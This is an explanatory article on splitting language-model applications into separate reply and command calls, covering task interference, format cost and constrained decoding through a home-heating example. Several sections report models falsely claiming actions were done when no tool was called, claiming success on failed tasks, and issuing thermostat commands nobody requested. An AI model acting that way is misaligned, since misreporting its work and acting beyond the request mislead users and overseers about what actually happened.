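# Splitting an LLM application into single-task model calls, and handling malformed commands safely

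## Answering questions and issuing commands with one model

Many applications use a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, for two jobs at once. It answers users' questions in ordinary sentences, and it writes commands for other software to carry out, such as booking a seat, moving a robot arm or turning down the heating. A user can overlook a clumsy sentence or ask again, but a command with one wrong field may crash the software that reads it or trigger an action nobody requested. Some developers therefore send the two jobs to the model as separate requests, each with its own instructions, and check the model's output before it reaches whatever it controls.

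### Calls, commands and the software around them

A *model call* is one request to a language model and the output it returns. The request contains a *prompt*, which usually includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's latest message, some of the earlier conversation and any data the model needs, such as a list of the heaters in the house. The *context* is all the text the model takes in during a call. Nothing carries over to the next call unless the application sends it again, and the amount it can send is limited. Home Assistant's *Ollama*, a manual page on running local models with an open-source home-automation program, gives default settings for a small model at home. The context is 8,192 tokens (word fragments), which must fit both the device list and the conversation, and it includes at most 20 past messages.

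A *command* is model output in a fixed form that software reads and may carry out. A common kind is the *tool call*, in which the model names a function and fills in its inputs. A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the fields and values a command may have. For example, Home Assistant's *Set thermostat target temperature* command requires a target and may include a temperature, an operating mode such as heat, or upper and lower limits instead of a single temperature. The target can be a device, a room or a whole floor, and targeting a floor changes every thermostat on it.

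According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, and the application's own code usually runs the operation and sends the result back in a further call. The *parser* is the software that turns the model's text into a command or reports that it cannot. The *executor* is the software that carries out the command after it passes the parser and any other checks.

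A *malformed command* is output that the parser cannot read or that does not fit the schema. A *valid but wrong command* fits the schema but does something the user did not want, such as setting the right temperature for the whole upper floor instead of the nursery. Parsing the output and checking it against the schema catches malformed commands but not valid but wrong ones, because the schema does not record what the user meant.

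A *combined call* is one model call that must reply to the user and produce any command. A *single-task instance* is a call, or a series of calls, whose prompt gives the model only one job. Two instances can run the same model file on the same machine. Home Assistant warns that smaller models may not hold a conversation reliably while they have tools available, and suggests setting up the same model twice with different prompts, once for conversation without tools and once for controlling the house with tools.

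### One request to a heating assistant

Suppose that someone asks a home-heating assistant: "Is 25 degrees too warm for a baby's room? If so, set it to 19." The request holds a question and an instruction, and the instruction depends on the answer. The Lullaby Trust's *What is the ideal baby room temperature?*, a charity's guidance on safer sleep for babies, gives 16 to 20 °C as comfortable, so the answer is yes and the thermostat should go to 19. Suppose also that the developer's prompt asks for a single object in JSON, a common text format made of named fields, with one field to speak and one to run. A good output looks like this:

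```json
{
  "reply": "Yes, 25 is too warm. The usual advice is 16 to 20 degrees. I'm turning it down to 19.",
  "command": {
    "action": "set_temperature",
    "target": "nursery",
    "temperature": 19
  }
}
```

The application speaks the reply and passes the command to the executor. The model writes the reply before the command runs, so "I'm turning it down" is accurate, while "I've turned it down" would be a guess.

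The output can go wrong in at least four ways without an attacker. One is that the model may put prose around the command, such as "Sure, here is the command" before the JSON and an offer of further help after it. A person can ignore the extra words, but a parser that accepts only a JSON object fails at the first letter, and the room stays at 25. The user may also hear nothing, because the reply is inside the rejected JSON. Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues (2023) saw this pattern in *ChatGPT for Robotics*. When they asked ChatGPT for code to drive robots, it usually returned a paragraph of free text followed by a block of code.

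Well-formed JSON can still contain an invented field, such as `"until": "07:00"`. A strict parser rejects the whole command, while a lenient one drops the unrecognised field, sets the room to 19 and leaves it there, even if the reply said the heating would come back up in the morning. Vemprala and colleagues found that ChatGPT made up inputs for functions when the prompt described those functions in too little detail. They recommend documenting each function as a programmer would, with clear inputs and outputs.

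If the user leaves out the second half of the request and only asks whether 25 degrees is too warm, the model might answer correctly but also send a command for 19. The command is well formed, so the parser passes it, the executor runs it, and the room starts cooling before the user has decided what to do. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) measured a related fault by offering models only tools irrelevant to the query, so any call was a mistake. The strongest models still made one 19.8% of the time on average, and the error rate among open-source models rose to 37.5%. The heating case may well be harder, because the tool does relate to the subject of the question.

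Finally, the model may reply "Done, it's 19 now" without issuing a command. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a false action claim, meaning that a reply reports a completed action that no tool call in that turn performed. The researchers gave four freely downloadable models of 8 to 14 billion parameters 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and things to remember. When the models had a tool for saving memories, 10.4% of the replies reported a preference as saved although the model had never called the tool. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, made no false action claims in 5,860 replies. That model also judged the replies in the study, so the zero deserves some caution, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the problem occurs mostly in small models, which are also the ones people run at home.

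Larger models can also have this problem in longer tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by models from eight families on a simulated customer-service test, where a database shows what really happened. The model's closing message reported success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. These figures cover more than missing commands, because they can include runs in which the model sent commands that did not complete the task.

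*Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) describes a similar problem from September 2026. Dozens of smartwatch owners complained that Google's assistant Gemini confirmed changes to lights, air conditioning and vacuum cleaners while the devices did nothing. Requests from a phone or a smart speaker appeared to work. Google later said that it had fixed the fault, according to *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026). The cause is unclear. The model may have written no command, or a good command may have been lost between the watch and the house, and the wearer could not tell which had happened. Some drivers then found that Gemini refused to control their homes from the car, so they at least knew that nothing had happened.

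### Systems that combine the two jobs

Developers have built combined calls in several forms, and some address part of this list. One prompt from Vemprala and colleagues required ChatGPT to put everything it wrote inside a question, reason or command tag. The prompt described a room with three chairs and two couches, and gave an example of how to respond when told to go to "the chair". The model should ask which chair, and once it had the answer, return code inside the command tag and an explanation inside the reason tag. ChatGPT then did the same with the couches, asking which one before it wrote any code.

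Tags like these separate prose from commands, so software can extract the command and leave the prose for the user. They don't ensure that the code is correct, so the researchers relied on a human "on the loop" to read the code or test it in a simulator before it went to a robot.

Fei, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-driven natural language interaction control framework for single-operator bimanual teleoperation*, combined answering and issuing commands more tightly. Their operator steers one robot arm by hand and directs a second by voice. GPT-3.5-turbo turns each spoken request into a JSON object with two fields. "Skill" names one of six arm functions, such as `Follow()`, and "Description" holds a sentence for the operator to hear. If no skill matches the request, the prompt tells the model to return an empty function and a sentence explaining that the arm will not act.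 Ordinary software detects the word "stop" and interrupts the arm at once, without sending the word to the model. The design also asks the operator to confirm a plan before the arm carries it out.

Ten people tried the system in simulation and succeeded in 62.7% of trials, a higher rate than when one person steered both arms or two people steered one each. These comparisons are between the whole assistant and human operators, so they don't test whether two separate calls would have chosen the skills more accurately. The format also doesn't require the two fields to agree. The object would still be valid if the sentence were a promise to follow the operator's arm and the skill were `Fetch()`.

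Current interfaces separate the reply to the user from the command. The sample response in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has one block of text, in which the model tells the user that it will check the weather in San Francisco, and another block with the name of the weather tool and its inputs. This removes much of the trouble with surrounding prose, because the application no longer has to find the command among sentences. However, the model still decides what to tell the user and whether to act in a single call. The small models that Tang and colleagues tested used this kind of built-in tool calling and still reported unsaved memories as saved.

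### Where the idea of splitting came from

The idea of dividing work among several model calls is older than ChatGPT. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) took it from crowdsourcing, where organisers split a large job into pieces small enough for separate workers. Each step in a chain is a fresh run of the same model with its own prompt, and its output goes into the next step's prompt. For example, to turn blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly review, one step extracts the problems, another suggests remedies for each, and a last step writes the paragraph.

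Twenty people did a writing task twice, once with a chain and once with an ordinary text box, using Google's LaMDA model both times. Two raters, who did not know which interface produced each result, preferred the chained one in 85% and 80% of the pairs. One participant using the text box asked the model, in a single instruction, to translate the previous English sentence into French and generate more English sentences about travel in Paris. The model could not follow the instruction, so the participant wrote the English sentences by hand.

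This result is encouraging for splitting but does not isolate its effect. Participants could and often did correct the text between steps, whereas no one does this between a heating assistant's calls. LaMDA was also far weaker than current models. In addition, a chain divides one job into successive stages, while a reply and a command are separate outputs from the same request. The paper's closest example to the heating assistant is a chatbot that classifies the type of question before answering it.

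By 2025 the advice was widely accepted as good practice. In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) list the "overloaded prompt", which attempts too many tasks at once, as a defect. Their example asks a model to translate Java code to Python, make it faster and summarise it. The model may do one task and neglect the others, or mix them up. The paper suggests using a chain of prompts or, failing that, a single prompt that spells out each required part.

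The taxonomy is more a record of what practitioners believe than proof of the point. Tian and colleagues compiled it from published research, suppliers' guidelines and rounds of discussion. For this defect they cite a 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning within a single prompt. They also say that whether something is a defect depends on the model and setting, and that the importance of each defect will change as models improve. A rule that worked for LaMDA may therefore not work for the models of 2026.

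The same taxonomy includes "integration mismatch", where output breaks the agreed format, such as by adding an extra field or using `defects` when the parser accepts only `defect`. The fix is largely in the software, which should validate the model's output and be tested together with the prompt.

These two pieces of advice rest on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that splitting makes failures rarer. Tests of it have to count malformed and mistaken commands when one call does both jobs and when each job has its own call, using the same model and the same requests. The second is that careful handling makes the remaining failures harmless, which depends on the parser, the executor and the *fail-safe default*, which is what the system does when it has no acceptable command. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, strict checks may prevent any damage even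 if a combined call fails often, and separate calls may still send the boiler a wrong temperature if nothing checks the command.

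## What happens when one prompt holds several tasks

A call that does two jobs will fail more often than a call that does one, even if the jobs never affect each other, because either job can fail. Suppose a model gets each of ten independent tasks right 98% of the time. It will get all ten right about 82% of the time (0.98^10). Splitting the work into ten calls does not change this if each call is still right 98% of the time. For one question and one command, the figure is about 96%, whether the application makes one call or two.

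*Task interference* is the loss of accuracy on one task caused by other tasks in the same prompt. Suppose a model is 98% accurate on each of ten tasks when each has its own prompt. If errors are independent, it has an 82% chance of getting all ten right. If combining the tasks in one prompt lowers accuracy on each to 91%, that chance drops to 39%. Separate calls can recover only the drop from 82% to 39%, because the other errors occur even when each task runs alone. To detect interference, an experimenter has to score each task individually, both alone and in the combined prompt. Average accuracy per task falls if the tasks interfere, but stays at 98% if errors merely accumulate. Experiments that score only the complete set can't distinguish the two effects.

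### Tasks that a model can solve alone

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful measurement of interference between tasks. The researchers gave each model every task on its own three times and kept only the tasks it solved all three times. They then joined these tasks, unchanged, into prompts of 3, 6, 10 or 20 and asked for all the answers in order. They measured baseline accuracy on the single tasks in fresh runs, so that tasks that had passed the filter by luck would not inflate it. They tested seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and one leading commercial model, Claude Opus 5.

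One of the eight test sets was GPQA-Diamond, a collection of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 5 answered some of these questions correctly in all three attempts when given them one at a time. Its accuracy on those questions fell by about 7 percentage points when a prompt held ten of them. Every open-weight model also lost accuracy on this set. Three small models trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, lost the most. In most test sets, fewer than 1% of responses reached the length limit, so lack of space does not explain the losses.

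Without the filter, Opus 5 lost much less accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, dropping from 89.5% with one question per prompt to 88.7% with six chosen at random. The groups were smaller, and the unfiltered set includes questions that the model usually gets wrong, which leave little accuracy to lose. The filtered figure is better evidence that interference exists, but the unfiltered one is closer to what a developer would notice. The table shows four of the models' unfiltered accuracy with one question per prompt and with six. The researchers ran Opus 5 only on GPQA-Diamond.

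| Test set | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3 14B | R1 Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | 89.5% → 88.7% | 83.2% → 79.2% | 61.5% → 51.8% | 47.7% → 32.1% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | – | 92.4% → 91.9% | 89.0% → 85.8% | 75.5% → 58.6% |
| OneWordQA (short facts) | – | 93.3% → 93.4% | 92.4% → 92.8% | 78.0% → 84.0% |

Most models did slightly better on OneWordQA, a set of short factual questions about things like capital cities and chemical symbols, when the questions were grouped than when they were asked alone. The same was true of StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take a few steps of common sense. Li and colleagues think models reason more than they need to about easy questions, and that this can lead to mistakes.

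R1 Qwen3 8B was an exception. It followed the required answer format well enough when given one question at a time, and scored 81.5% on OneWordQA. In groups of six, its score fell to 28.6% because it often stopped using the format and the grading software could not read its answers. This is the same kind of failure as a malformed command. On a set of competition mathematics problems, software could not parse about 11% of the grouped responses, mostly because the model returned fewer answers than there were problems. A heating assistant would fail in the equivalent way if it wrote a good reply but left out the command.

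### Less reasoning for each task

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the number of tokens in this reasoning roughly measures how much work a task receives. To see how a model divided its reasoning among the tasks in a group, Li and colleagues labelled the tasks Q01, Q02 and so on, told the model to name the label whenever it turned to a task, and counted the tokens that followed each label. As the groups grew, each task received less reasoning, although the prompt set no limit per task.

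The decline roughly follows a power law. If T(1) is the number of reasoning tokens that a task receives alone, and T(k) the number that it receives in a group of k tasks, then:

```text
T(k) / T(1) ≈ k^m

median m = -0.54, so for k = 10:   10^(-0.54) ≈ 0.29
```

A task in a group of ten therefore receives about 29% of the reasoning it would receive alone. A task that uses 5,000 reasoning tokens alone gets about 1,440 in the group. Ten tasks together take only about 2.9 times as much reasoning as one.

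Values of m varied widely around the median, from −0.88 to −0.04 across the open-weight models and test sets. Qwen3.8 27B, the strongest of these models, had a median of −0.15, which means that each task in a prompt of ten gets 71% of the reasoning it would get alone. The researchers did not fit the curve for Opus 5, but its total output per GPQA-Diamond question fell by only 18% when questions were grouped in sixes, compared with 36% for Qwen3.8 27B and at least 67% for the other open-weight models. Opus 5 and Qwen3.8 27B also lost the least accuracy.

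Within a group, hard and easy tasks lose about the same fraction of their reasoning, but the loss harms the hard ones more. If a model writes far more than it needs about an easy question, it can drop most of that text and still answer correctly. The same proportional cut on a question that needs long reasoning can leave too little to reach the answer. Li and colleagues call such tasks *fragile*.

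They checked this explanation by giving models one task at a time and cutting off the reasoning at about the length the task had received in a group. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, with the largest losses on tasks that normally take long reasoning. It fell further than when models shortened their own reasoning, presumably because a model that does so can still reach a conclusion. The experiment shows that too little reasoning is enough to cause such failures, but the researchers say they don't know why models write less when tasks are grouped.

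Training can reduce the loss of accuracy without restoring the lost reasoning. The researchers tested versions of OLMo 3 7B, another open-weight model, from three stages of its training. All three shortened their reasoning at similar rates, but the final version, which had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lost much less accuracy as a result than the two earlier ones.

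The order of tasks can also matter. When a prompt held twenty mathematics problems, most models wrote less about the later ones and made more mistakes on them, though Qwen3.8 27B did not. A prompt that asks for a reply first and a command last puts the command where most models did worse, but an effect that builds up over twenty problems may be negligible with only two tasks.

Which tasks are fragile also depends on the model. Within a single model, much the same tasks failed at different group sizes, with a correlation of 0.81 after correction for noise, but the correlation between different models was only 0.24. Developers who switch models should therefore retest their combined prompts, even if the new model is better overall.

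Li and colleagues did not test groups of two tasks, such as one question plus one command. If their curve extends to k = 2, each task would keep about 69% of its reasoning at the median, or 90% for Qwen3.8 27B, but they fitted the curve to larger groups. All the tasks in a prompt also came from the same test set and did not depend on one another, neither of which is true of the request about the baby's room.

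If the explanation does carry over, sharing a call with a long answer should do little harm to simple commands. Setting the nursery to 19 degrees takes hardly any reasoning, so a model can write less about it and still get it right. A command that the model has to work out, such as a week's heating schedule around changing electricity prices, would be more likely to suffer.

### Large batches and mixed problems

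Earlier results were more reassuring. *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4, on six kinds of classification task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. The models classified 75.5% of the texts correctly when given one at a time and 72.3% when given batches of 3 to 100. Each text was scored separately, so the 3.2-point drop is interference, not accumulation. Choosing a label takes little reasoning, so this small loss is consistent with the later results on short factual questions.

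The loss was larger when the problems in a prompt were of different kinds. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues combined two to ten reasoning problems in a prompt, each from a different test set, so a prompt might include both an arithmetic problem and a common-sense question. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B, and predicted each model's accuracy from its scores on the same test sets when given one problem at a time. Accuracy was lower than predicted in 81.7% of the comparisons, by 13.5 points on average, and higher in the rest, by only 2.9 points on average. Both models had performed well when given several problems from a single test set.

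The shortfall appeared even with two problems in the prompt. Of these results, this is the closest to one question plus one command, and it suggests that switching between kinds of work itself worsens performance. However, both models are now far behind the best, and neither problem in a pair was a command, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how much a current assistant would lose.

At the other extreme, *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested sixteen models on up to 2,000 items at once. The tasks were simple, such as counting the positive reviews in a list, and included only items that every model had judged correctly when given that item alone. On seven of the eight tasks, the models gave the right total more than 60% of the time with fewer than 50 items. Accuracy fell noticeably above 200 items,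 and at 2,000 every model was below 20%. The number of items affected accuracy more than the length of the text did.

Much of the early decline could be accumulated error, because Chen and colleagues scored only the final total. A model that judges each review correctly 99% of the time has only a 61% chance of judging fifty in a row correctly, even if the reviews don't interfere with each other. The largest batches also had a separate problem. In a version of the test where models also had to list their judgement of each item, software could not parse nearly 30% of the outputs at 2,000 items. A home assistant will rarely face a request that large, but an application that summarises a day's sensor readings in one call might.

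### When the input contains a question

A prompt can also hold a second task by accident, when the text to be processed looks like an instruction. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, call this *instructional distraction*. They asked six models to translate, proofread, rewrite or change the style of 2,000 texts that contained questions, mathematics problems or requests for code. A model asked to translate a mathematics problem should return the same problem in another language, but the models often solved it instead.

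Questions caused the most trouble. When the text was a passage ending with a question about it, the models followed the real instruction only 5.1% of the time on average, compared with 73.8% for mathematics problems and 61.2% for requests for code. Most of the failures that the researchers read were attempts to answer the question. GPT-4o was both tested and used as the grader, but the output lengths support the low scores, since a translation should be about as long as the original and most outputs were far shorter.

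Warnings helped only a little. Even when the prompt told Llama 3.1 70B to treat any question in the text as text and not solve it, the model translated only 13% of the passages with questions properly. Longer passages made things worse, with GPT-4o succeeding on 31% of passages that averaged 362 tokens and 2% of those that averaged about 3,000. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do better, so these figures illustrate the problem rather than current failure rates.

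This fault matters for splitting because a single-task instance still receives the user's whole message. An instance meant only to write commands might answer "Is 25 degrees too warm for a baby's room?", and the parser would then receive a sentence about safe temperatures instead of a command. A developer who splits the calls still has to test the command-writing instance on messages that contain questions, or remove the questions before they reach it.

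### Tasks that help each other

Tasks in the same prompt can also make each other easier. In *MULTI-TASK INFERENCE*, Son, Baek and colleagues (2024) built 25 compound tasks, each from two or three smaller ones, and tested eleven models on them, using either one call for the whole task or a separate call for each part. GPT-4 got every part right in 42.9% of cases with one call and in 30.8% with separate calls. The gap was larger when each part depended on the one before (43.2% against 25.8%) than when the parts shared a subject but did not depend on each other (42.5% against 35.7%). Several smaller models did worse with everything in one call.

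These scores count only complete successes, so accumulated errors lower both figures in each pair and cannot explain why one call did better. Son and colleagues suggest that having the next instruction in the prompt helps the model. Adding the second instruction to the prompt for the first part raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on that part of the dependent tasks from 44.6% to 46.3%. One smaller model, Tulu 13B, improved from 15.7% to 25.3%, while others hardly changed.

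The researchers also read 107 cases that GPT-4 solved with a single call but not with separate calls. In a quarter of them, the separate call gave no answer to the first part because the model judged none of the options plausible. When given the whole task in one call, it picked an option anyway, since the next part required an answer. In another 8%, the separate call gave several answers where the task required one. More than half of the cases showed no clear pattern, so these two problems explain only part of the gain from using a single call.

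If the benefit comes from knowing what the next step needs, a developer who splits the calls may be able to keep some of it by describing in the first prompt what the second call will do with the answer. In the heating example, the developer could state in the first prompt that a later call will change the thermostat if the model judges 25 degrees too warm. That should encourage a definite yes or no rather than a paragraph on how babies differ.

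The advantage of a shared prompt shrinks when the tasks have little to do with each other. Son and colleagues also tested pairs of mostly translation and summarisation tasks, scoring the outputs from 0 to 1 by how closely their wording matched a reference text. On the first task, GPT-4 scored 0.47 in a separate call and 0.39 in a shared one. On the final task, it scored 0.39 in a separate call and 0.38 in a shared one.

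Separate calls can also contradict each other. In another part of their study, Wang and colleagues asked models to list, by number, the texts that belonged to each class. Models were 19.9 points less accurate when each class had its own call than when one call covered all the classes. With separate calls, they more often assigned a text to two classes or to none. In a single call, the model can take into account what it has already written.

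The same could happen to a reply and a command. If two calls process the request about the baby's room independently, one might tell the user that 25 degrees is fine while the other turns the heating down. Each output would make sense on its own, and the command would fit its schema. Linked tasks like this one did better in a single call, so a design with two calls has to pass the decision from one to the other.

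### Tests that mix conversation and commands

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents WildToolBench, the tool-use test closest to this situation. It consists of 256 conversations with four requests each. Some requests need one tool call and some need several, while others need the model only to answer without a tool or ask the user for a missing detail. The researchers tested 57 models, and none got all four requests right in more than 15% of the conversations.

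That headline figure is low mostly because errors accumulate across requests. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, handled 61% of the individual requests correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get four in a row right about 14% of the time, and it did so in 14.5% of the conversations. For GPT-5, the prediction is 5.8% and the result was 5.9%. The low scores therefore show that the individual requests were hard, and are not in themselves evidence that the requests interfered with one another.

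A better sign of interference is that accuracy fell as users changed the kind of request more often within a conversation, in some cases by as much as 30% between no changes and three. Yu and colleagues give two reasons. Conversations with many changes contain harder requests, which is not interference. But models also tend to repeat what they did before, so a model that has just called a tool is more likely to call one again. For example, after three commands in a row, a heating assistant might treat a question about the temperature as another command.

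Models were good at recognising plain conversation. Gemini 2.0 Thinking responded correctly to 95% of the requests that needed no tool, but to only 52% of those where it should have asked for a missing detail. Models often called a tool instead of asking. Inputs of the wrong type made up at most 3.5% of the errors of any leading model that the researchers list, while wrong tools and unnecessary calls were far more common. Most errors were therefore commands that a parser would accept.

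WildToolBench mixes conversation and commands across a dialogue but not within one message, and it doesn't test handling the two jobs in separate calls. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) tested a separate call for choosing tools. That call lists every available tool and writes yes or no beside each, and a later call writes the reply. Over ten models and 6,400 trials, accuracy in choosing tools rose from 69.1% with the models' built-in tool calling to 87.5%.

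Johnson and colleagues attribute part of this gain to less interference between tasks, but their experiment does not show how much. The new design also replaced JSON with plain words, which avoids any accuracy that may be lost by requiring JSON, and made the model consider every tool on the list. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement. The researchers did not score the replies, and none of the tools needed an input such as a room or a temperature.

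Other work on tool use tends to assume this effect or not test for it. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) cites earlier research for the claim that long tool descriptions in a prompt interfere with a model's conversation and reasoning, and proposes using a separate small model to choose the tools. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark built from conversations, tests function calls and response quality separately. A prompt in *Live API-Bench* (2025) includes an instruction to return only function calls. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how well the same model writes commands when it also has to talk to the user.

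## What producing a fixed format costs a model

A call that only writes commands still has to write them in a form that software can read, and this requirement can lower accuracy. *Format cost* is the size of the loss:

```text
format cost = accuracy with free-form output − accuracy with the required format
```

If a model solves 60% of a set of problems when it can write freely and 51% when it must return JSON, the format cost is 9 percentage points. A negative figure means the format helped.

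Studies differ in how they score answers that a parser can't read. Some search the text for the answer and score that, so any drop in accuracy they measure from requiring a format reflects only wrong answers. Others count every unreadable answer as wrong, which lowers the scores for formats that aren't enforced. In an application, a correctly formatted wrong answer becomes a valid but incorrect command.

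### Blocking tokens that break the format

A developer can describe the format in the prompt, enforce it during generation, or do both. The usual way to enforce it is *constrained decoding*, which blocks every token that would break the format. It works as follows:

1. Before generation starts, software converts the schema into rules for which tokens may come next at each point in the output.
2. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
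3. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and moves on to the next step.

The third step has a simple formula:

```text
p'(token) = p(token) / Z    if the format allows the token
p'(token) = 0               if it does not

Z = total probability of all the allowed tokens
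```

Suppose that the model has written `"temperature":` and the schema requires a whole number. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Model's own probability | Any whole number allowed | Only 16 to 20 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `19` | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1 |
| `25` | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| `"` | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| `about` | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The quotation mark would have started text such as "19 degrees", which a parser expecting a number would reject. Blocking it and `about` leaves Z = 0.60, so the probability of 19 rises to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The probability of 25 also rises, from 0.15 to 0.25, because 25 is a whole number too and constrained decoding doesn't guarantee that the output is true, only that it has the right form.

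Tighter limits can remove some wrong values, as the last column shows. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) call these validity constraints in *Constrained Decoding*. They prove that, for a given prompt and reasoning, blocking tokens can't make the right answer less likely as long as the format allows that answer, because Z is never more than 1 and dividing by it never lowers a probability. The proof doesn't apply if the limits exclude the right answer. For example, if the limits are 16 to 20 degrees, someone who wants the living room at 22 would get a number in that range.

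Blocking also works only one token at a time. Suppose the schema allows the targets nursery, kitchen and bathroom, but the user asks for the bedroom. If the model's vocabulary splits "bedroom" into "b" and "edroom", the software allows the "b" because "bathroom" starts with it. Only the rest of "bathroom" can follow, so the command heats the bathroom instead of the bedroom.

Even when the format is guaranteed, an output that reaches its length limit may stop halfway through an object, and no parser can use the result.

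### The origin of the dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the current debate about whether fixed formats reduce a model's performance. They compared five models' free-form answers, including those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, with answers in formats described in the prompt and answers in JSON mode, which makes a model return valid JSON. Stricter formats generally reduced performance more on reasoning tasks. On school mathematics problems, for example, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in plain text and 48.9% when the prompt specified a JSON schema.

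Parsing errors probably explain part of that drop, since nearly 23% of the model's JSON answers to these problems had them. In a second test, models joined the last letters of several words. Llama's JSON answers had almost no parsing errors there, but accuracy was still 38 points lower than in plain text, so parsing errors can't explain that gap.

GPT-3.5 had a different problem on the letter-joining task. In JSON mode, every response put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model gave its answer before working it out. Field order matters for commands too. If the heating assistant's JSON puts the reply before the command, the model can use the reply to work out whether 25 degrees is too warm before it writes a temperature.

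On classification tasks, however, where models had to pick a label, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented some mistakes.

Will Kurt then repeated the reasoning tests and found that structured output improved the results. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kurt blamed the original result on prompts that were not equivalent across formats. Later studies have therefore tried to separate the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of enforcing the format.

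### The prompt does more harm than the decoder

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered in simple JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX formats, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. When the parser failed, the researchers looked for the answer in the text, so they measured the quality of the answers separately from their form.

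Formatted output from the open-weight models was compared with free-form output 144 times, once for each combination of model, test, format and decoding method. The difference was statistically significant in 76 comparisons, and formatted output did worse in 72 of those. If formats had no effect, chance would produce about seven significant results, split evenly between losses and gains. Significant losses were most common in mathematics, where they occurred in 40 of 48 comparisons, while the science questions had only six.

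To find the source of the loss, Lee and colleagues ran the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, test and format that showed a significant effect, the effect was already significant when the format was only requested in the prompt. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve the quality of the answers.

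The likely reason is that models reason less when they have to fill in a format. Across about 110,000 pairs of formatted and unformatted answers to the same question, the formatted answer was shorter 71% of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong least often when the two answers were similar in length, and more than 40% of the time when the format shortened or lengthened the answer most. This resembles the shortened reasoning in prompts that hold several tasks, although the evidence about formats is only correlational.

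Nguyen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the prompt with eleven open-weight models. When the prompt and the expected format stayed the same, constrained decoding did as well as unconstrained decoding or better. Restricting the decoder to possible answers, such as exactly four letters, helped more than enforcing the format alone. These results seem to conflict with the 1.6 points that Lee and colleagues attribute to the decoder, but the two studies score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count an unreadable answer as wrong, so a method that prevents unreadable answers gains points that it could not gain in Lee and colleagues' study.

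Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found that constrained decoding itself pushes models away from their natural phrasing and toward wording they assign lower probability. In their tests of 11 models, those trained to follow instructions often did worse at generating text under constraints, but their classification performance stayed about the same.

The commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested mostly did not show this loss. When the prompt described the format but nothing enforced it, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1 to 3 points higher on average than with free-form output. The older GPT-5 nano scored 5.2 points lower.

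Enforcing a format could still reduce accuracy sharply. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 88.9% to 29.5% when the decoder enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which fit the format but didn't answer the problem. It didn't have this problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output covered mainly JSON.

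### Answering first and formatting afterwards

*Two-pass generation* lets the model answer freely first and format the answer afterwards. In the version Lee and colleagues tested, the first call contained only the task, and a second call turned the answer into JSON or another format. Compared with a single call that had to produce the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons on the open-weight models and worsened it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points.

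Letting the model think before giving a single formatted answer raised scores more, by 9.2 points on average, but was riskier. Scores rose in 43 comparisons and fell in 11, most of them on the logic puzzles. Most of the loss remained when the prompt included examples or a fuller description of the format.

Two-pass generation also helped with writing, where thinking first did not. A judge model scored Qwen3 8B's free-form writing at 51.5%. The score was 13.7 points lower when the model wrote directly in LaTeX, and 6.1 points lower when it wrote the text first and then converted it to LaTeX. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging changed the pattern little, so the writing itself was worse. A combined call may have a similar problem, because it often puts the reply to the user inside the format along with the command.

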